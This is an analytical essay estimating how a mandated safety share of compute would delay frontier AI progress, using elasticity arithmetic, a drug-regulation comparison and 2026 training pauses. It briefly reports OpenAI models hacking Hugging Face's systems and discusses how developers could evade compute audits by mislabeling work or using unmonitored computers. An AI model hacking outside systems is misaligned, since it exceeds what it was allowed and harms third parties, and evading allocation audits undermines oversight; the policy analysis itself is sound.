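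Two figures from 2026 allow a crude check. According to the filing that Gan cites, Anthropic spent $1.39 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2025 and four times as much, $5.56 billion, in the same quarter of 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that an independent monitoring group found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in November 2026 as a year earlier. If four times the inputs doubled the pace, the elasticity is 0.5, since 4^0.5 = 2.

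This only weakly supports Gan's assumption, because the two figures cover different twelve-month periods and compute was not the only thing that changed. Soni reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from 1 percent in March. The elasticity for compute is below 0.5 if better models produced part of the doubling, and above 0.5 if spending rose faster than usable computing power.

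The elasticity also depends on what the rule covers. Gan's 0.5 applies to compute, with staff unchanged, but a required share of the whole research budget would also move researchers to safety work. Suppose a 1 percent cut in compute slows progress by 0.5 percent and a 1 percent cut in staff slows it by another 0.3 percent. A rule on the whole budget then has an elasticity of 0.8, and the worked example takes about 32 months instead of 29. The 0.3 is invented, but a rule like the one Bengio and colleagues had in mind would probably add some slowdown from the loss of staff.

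### When compute keeps growing

The worked example assumes a fixed budget, although the largest developers' budgets are growing very fast. Gan's model allows for this. It describes the pace of progress as

pace = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

where K is the developer's total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive a model of capability F is as a research tool. In Gan's main scenario, compute doubles every six months and a developer would reach a certain very advanced level of AI in 18 months at full speed. Halving the research share delays that by 4.1 months. If compute did not grow, the delay would be 7.5 months.

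The same method applies to the example of a one-third share. With an elasticity of 0.5 and compute doubling every six months, research capacity doubles every twelve. Over 24 months, a developer at full speed accumulates 2² − 1 = 3 units of research (in units chosen to simplify the arithmetic). A developer working at 0.84 of that pace reaches the same total when a full-speed developer would have accumulated 3 ÷ 0.84 = 3.58 units. This happens when 2^(t/12) = 4.58, after about 26 months. The rule therefore delays the developer by a little over two months, compared with almost five under a fixed budget. With an elasticity of 1, the delay is about three months, compared with ten.

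The rule delays a growing developer only briefly because growth soon replaces the compute diverted to safety. To replace 30 percent of its capability inputs, the developer needs 1.43 times as much total compute, which takes about three months to reach at this rate of growth. The delay cannot exceed those three months, whatever the elasticity or the length of the path.

Gan calls a six-month doubling time a fast case, drawn from Anthropic's spending in a year when it was among the fastest-growing developers. If compute doubled only once a year, the limit would be about six months. Growth may well slow, because developers can grow only as fast as factories make chips once they have most of the world's compute. They can still expand by taking a larger share for now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the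 end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

The method can also check a much more drastic proposal. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose deliberately slowing AI by capping the share of compute used for capability research. In their example of a developer under no restrictions, capability research takes 64 percent of all compute. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

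Such a cap would leave capability research with less than a quarter of its compute. In Gan's scenario, that would delay the 18-month path by about nine months and a longer path by at most about twelve and a half. This roughly agrees with Larsen and Dean's estimate, though they may have reached theirs differently. A one-third safety share would leave 70 percent of capability inputs in place, so it is far milder than the proposals that aim to slow AI.

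### Who gives up the compute

A rule could also set the safety share as a fraction of all compute, including the compute that serves customers. The delay then depends on how much of the added safety compute the developer takes from capability research rather than from customers. Gan's reference developer uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. The table shows the effect of raising the safety share to a third of the total, with total compute held fixed.

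| Source of the extra safety compute | Capability research | Customers | Months for 24 months of progress, elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers only | 50% | 17% | 24 | 24 |
| Both, in proportion | 35% | 32% | 29 | 34 |
| Capability research only | 22% | 45% | 36 | 55 |

The same rule could therefore have no effect on capabilities or more than double the time they take to develop. Gan finds that the source a regulator should prefer depends partly on how much compute already goes to research. When research gets more than about 64 percent of compute, cutting it is the more efficient way to make AI safer, and based on its 2026 accounts, Anthropic seems to be above that share.

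A company left to choose might cut service to customers before it cut capability research. Anthropic says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, and that it is "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that it already turns away paying work to keep compute in research. If so, a developer in its position would probably make that choice, and the rule would slow its progress less than the formula predicts.

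Some proposals would close off that option. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Gan, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest minimum shares for customers as well as for safety research, so the extra compute would have to come from capabilities. They also argue that slowing down would shrink the American lead over China by less than the length of the delay. Chinese companies train partly on the output of American models and could steal American methods, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down.

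### What the drug estimate implies

The comparison with Britain suggested that the 1962 law multiplied the research cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which leaves 56 to 43 percent as many drugs for the same money. To slow AI by as much with a required safety share, the formula has to satisfy

[(1 − s₁) ÷ 0.95]^ε = 1 ÷ cost factor

With an elasticity of 1, the factor of 1.8 corresponds to a safety share of about 47 percent, and the factor of 2.3 to about 59 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the shares are 71 and 82 percent, because moving money away from capabilities then slows progress less. Even with the elasticity fixed at 1, the plausible range for the main drug estimate, 1.5 to 3.7, gives shares of 37 to 74 percent.

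By this measure, a required one-third safety share would slow AI progress less than the 1962 law slowed drug development. Its effect would be like multiplying the cost of each unit of progress by 1.43 at an elasticity of 1, or by 1.19 at an elasticity of 0.5.

The 1962 drug law is only a loose comparison for a required safety share. The law made each new drug more expensive to develop, and the FDA could still keep the finished drug off the market. A required safety share would leave the remaining capability research as productive as before and would not block any product. A developer that had met its share would also have no further obligation, whereas the FDA could always ask for another trial.

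Drug development and AI may also respond differently to money. Grabowski and colleagues found no sign that drugs per dollar depended on the size of the budget. This is consistent with an elasticity of about 1, meaning that halving a drug company's effective budget would halve its output. If the elasticity for AI is nearer 0.5, the same cut would slow AI by only about 30 percent.

Gan's growth calculation adds to the difference between drug companies and AI developers. Drug companies' research spending also grew severalfold, but over two decades. An AI developer whose compute quadruples in a year can make up for losing a third of its inputs far sooner than a drug company could.

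### The 2026 training pauses

The formula uses assumed values, so it would help to look at a real pause, such as OpenAI's in 2026. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that the company found its new model, Astra, to be extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after discovering that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two accounts may overlap.

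The formula can give an upper limit on the slowdown. A developer that stopped all capability research for three weeks in a year would lose about 6 percent of the year's progress. With an elasticity of 1, raising the safety share from 5 to about 10 percent for the whole year would cause the same loss. With an elasticity of 0.5, the share would have to rise to about 16 percent.

The actual loss was probably smaller, since OpenAI stopped only particular runs and not all its research. Other teams can use the chips that one team cannot. According to its filing, Anthropic moves a single pool of compute between research, model development and customers, and a company that works this way loses little computing time when one project stops. Some of the paused work also went ahead later, so OpenAI may have lost time on one model but still learned most of what it would have.

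Neither account measures how much later OpenAI's next models will arrive, and nobody can observe when they would have arrived without the pauses. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop a major project for weeks and carry on, but not that a longer or compulsory stop would be as easy to recover from.

A company also chooses its own pauses, and it is likely to choose ones that do little harm to its business. Rodriguez argues that every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI also released Astra after testers said they could not tell whether the model was safe.

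Anthropic has slowed down in a different way. It says in its filing that it has delayed releases and limited who could use some models first so that safety measures could keep up. Yet the monitoring group found that the company was working about twice as fast as a year earlier. The effect of precautions of this size is hard to detect amid such fast growth, though the company might have sped up even more without them.

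### What would make the effect smaller

A low required share would have no effect on a company that already exceeds it. At Anthropic's present spending, a 5 percent requirement would change nothing. A 10 percent requirement might constrain the company, depending on whether the regulator measured the safety share of all research or only of research done by AI.

Congress could also write a rule that applies only when risks become serious. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the think tank Institute for Progress, would have companies move resources from the riskiest research to safety work, and to spreading the benefits of existing AI, only after AI's role in its own development crossed a set threshold. Until then, such a rule would require almost nothing of companies beyond preparation.

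Developers could relabel their work to help meet a required safety share. A project that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might count as either safety or capability research. Anthropic's 6 percent would rise without any change in its work if it counted projects that serve both aims as safety. Larsen and Dean propose the strictest rule, treating anything that improves capabilities at all as capability research. In the longer version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) count misclassified research among the loopholes that worry them most, and note that it can happen without deliberate deception.

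One proposal would have companies log every job that runs on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and let an outside auditor check the result. Its proponents think the basic version would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that extra checks could hold the error to about 6 percent. An error of that size would matter little if the required safety share were a third, but if it were a tenth, the error could offset most of the increase in that share. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that a company could evade almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers.

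Safety research can speed up capabilities even when everyone labels it honestly. In some of Gan's scenarios, a unit of compute spent on safety advances capabilities a fifth as much as a unit spent on capability research. On that assumption, the worked example takes about 31 months instead of 34 at an elasticity of 1, and about 27 instead of 29 at an elasticity of 0.5.

A developer could also meet a one-third safety share without cutting capability research by increasing its research budget by about 43 percent, which is possible for a company whose compute spending quadrupled in a year. A smaller competitor that cannot raise the money would slow down by the full amount, so the rule could widen the gap between large and small developers, as the drug rules seem to have done.

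### What would make the effect larger

If a regulator also had to approve each model, the review time would add to the formula's delay. A review before public release would mainly postpone sales, because the developer could keep using the model for research in the meantime. A review before internal use would slow research too, because Claude and similar models now do much of it.

Changing the requirements during a long project, a milder version of a nuclear backfit, could slow development more than the share itself. If a regulator decided that some of the work no longer counted as safety research, the developer would have to make up the shortfall at short notice, perhaps by halting a training run.

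AI progress could also compound. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems is already speeding up its work. It says this trend could lead to a system able to design its own successor, but that this isn't inevitable. If progress does compound, a slower developer would have weaker models to help with its research, which would slow it further.

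In Gan's model, this feedback does not lengthen the delay in reaching a given level of capability beyond the months already calculated. The developer passes through the same levels in the same order, only later. But the feedback does put the developer further behind on any given date. In his scenario, the most advanced model does research ten times as fast as the first one with the same compute, so a two-month delay leaves the developer much further behind near the end of the path than at the beginning. A rival not subject to the rule could pull a long way ahead in those two months.
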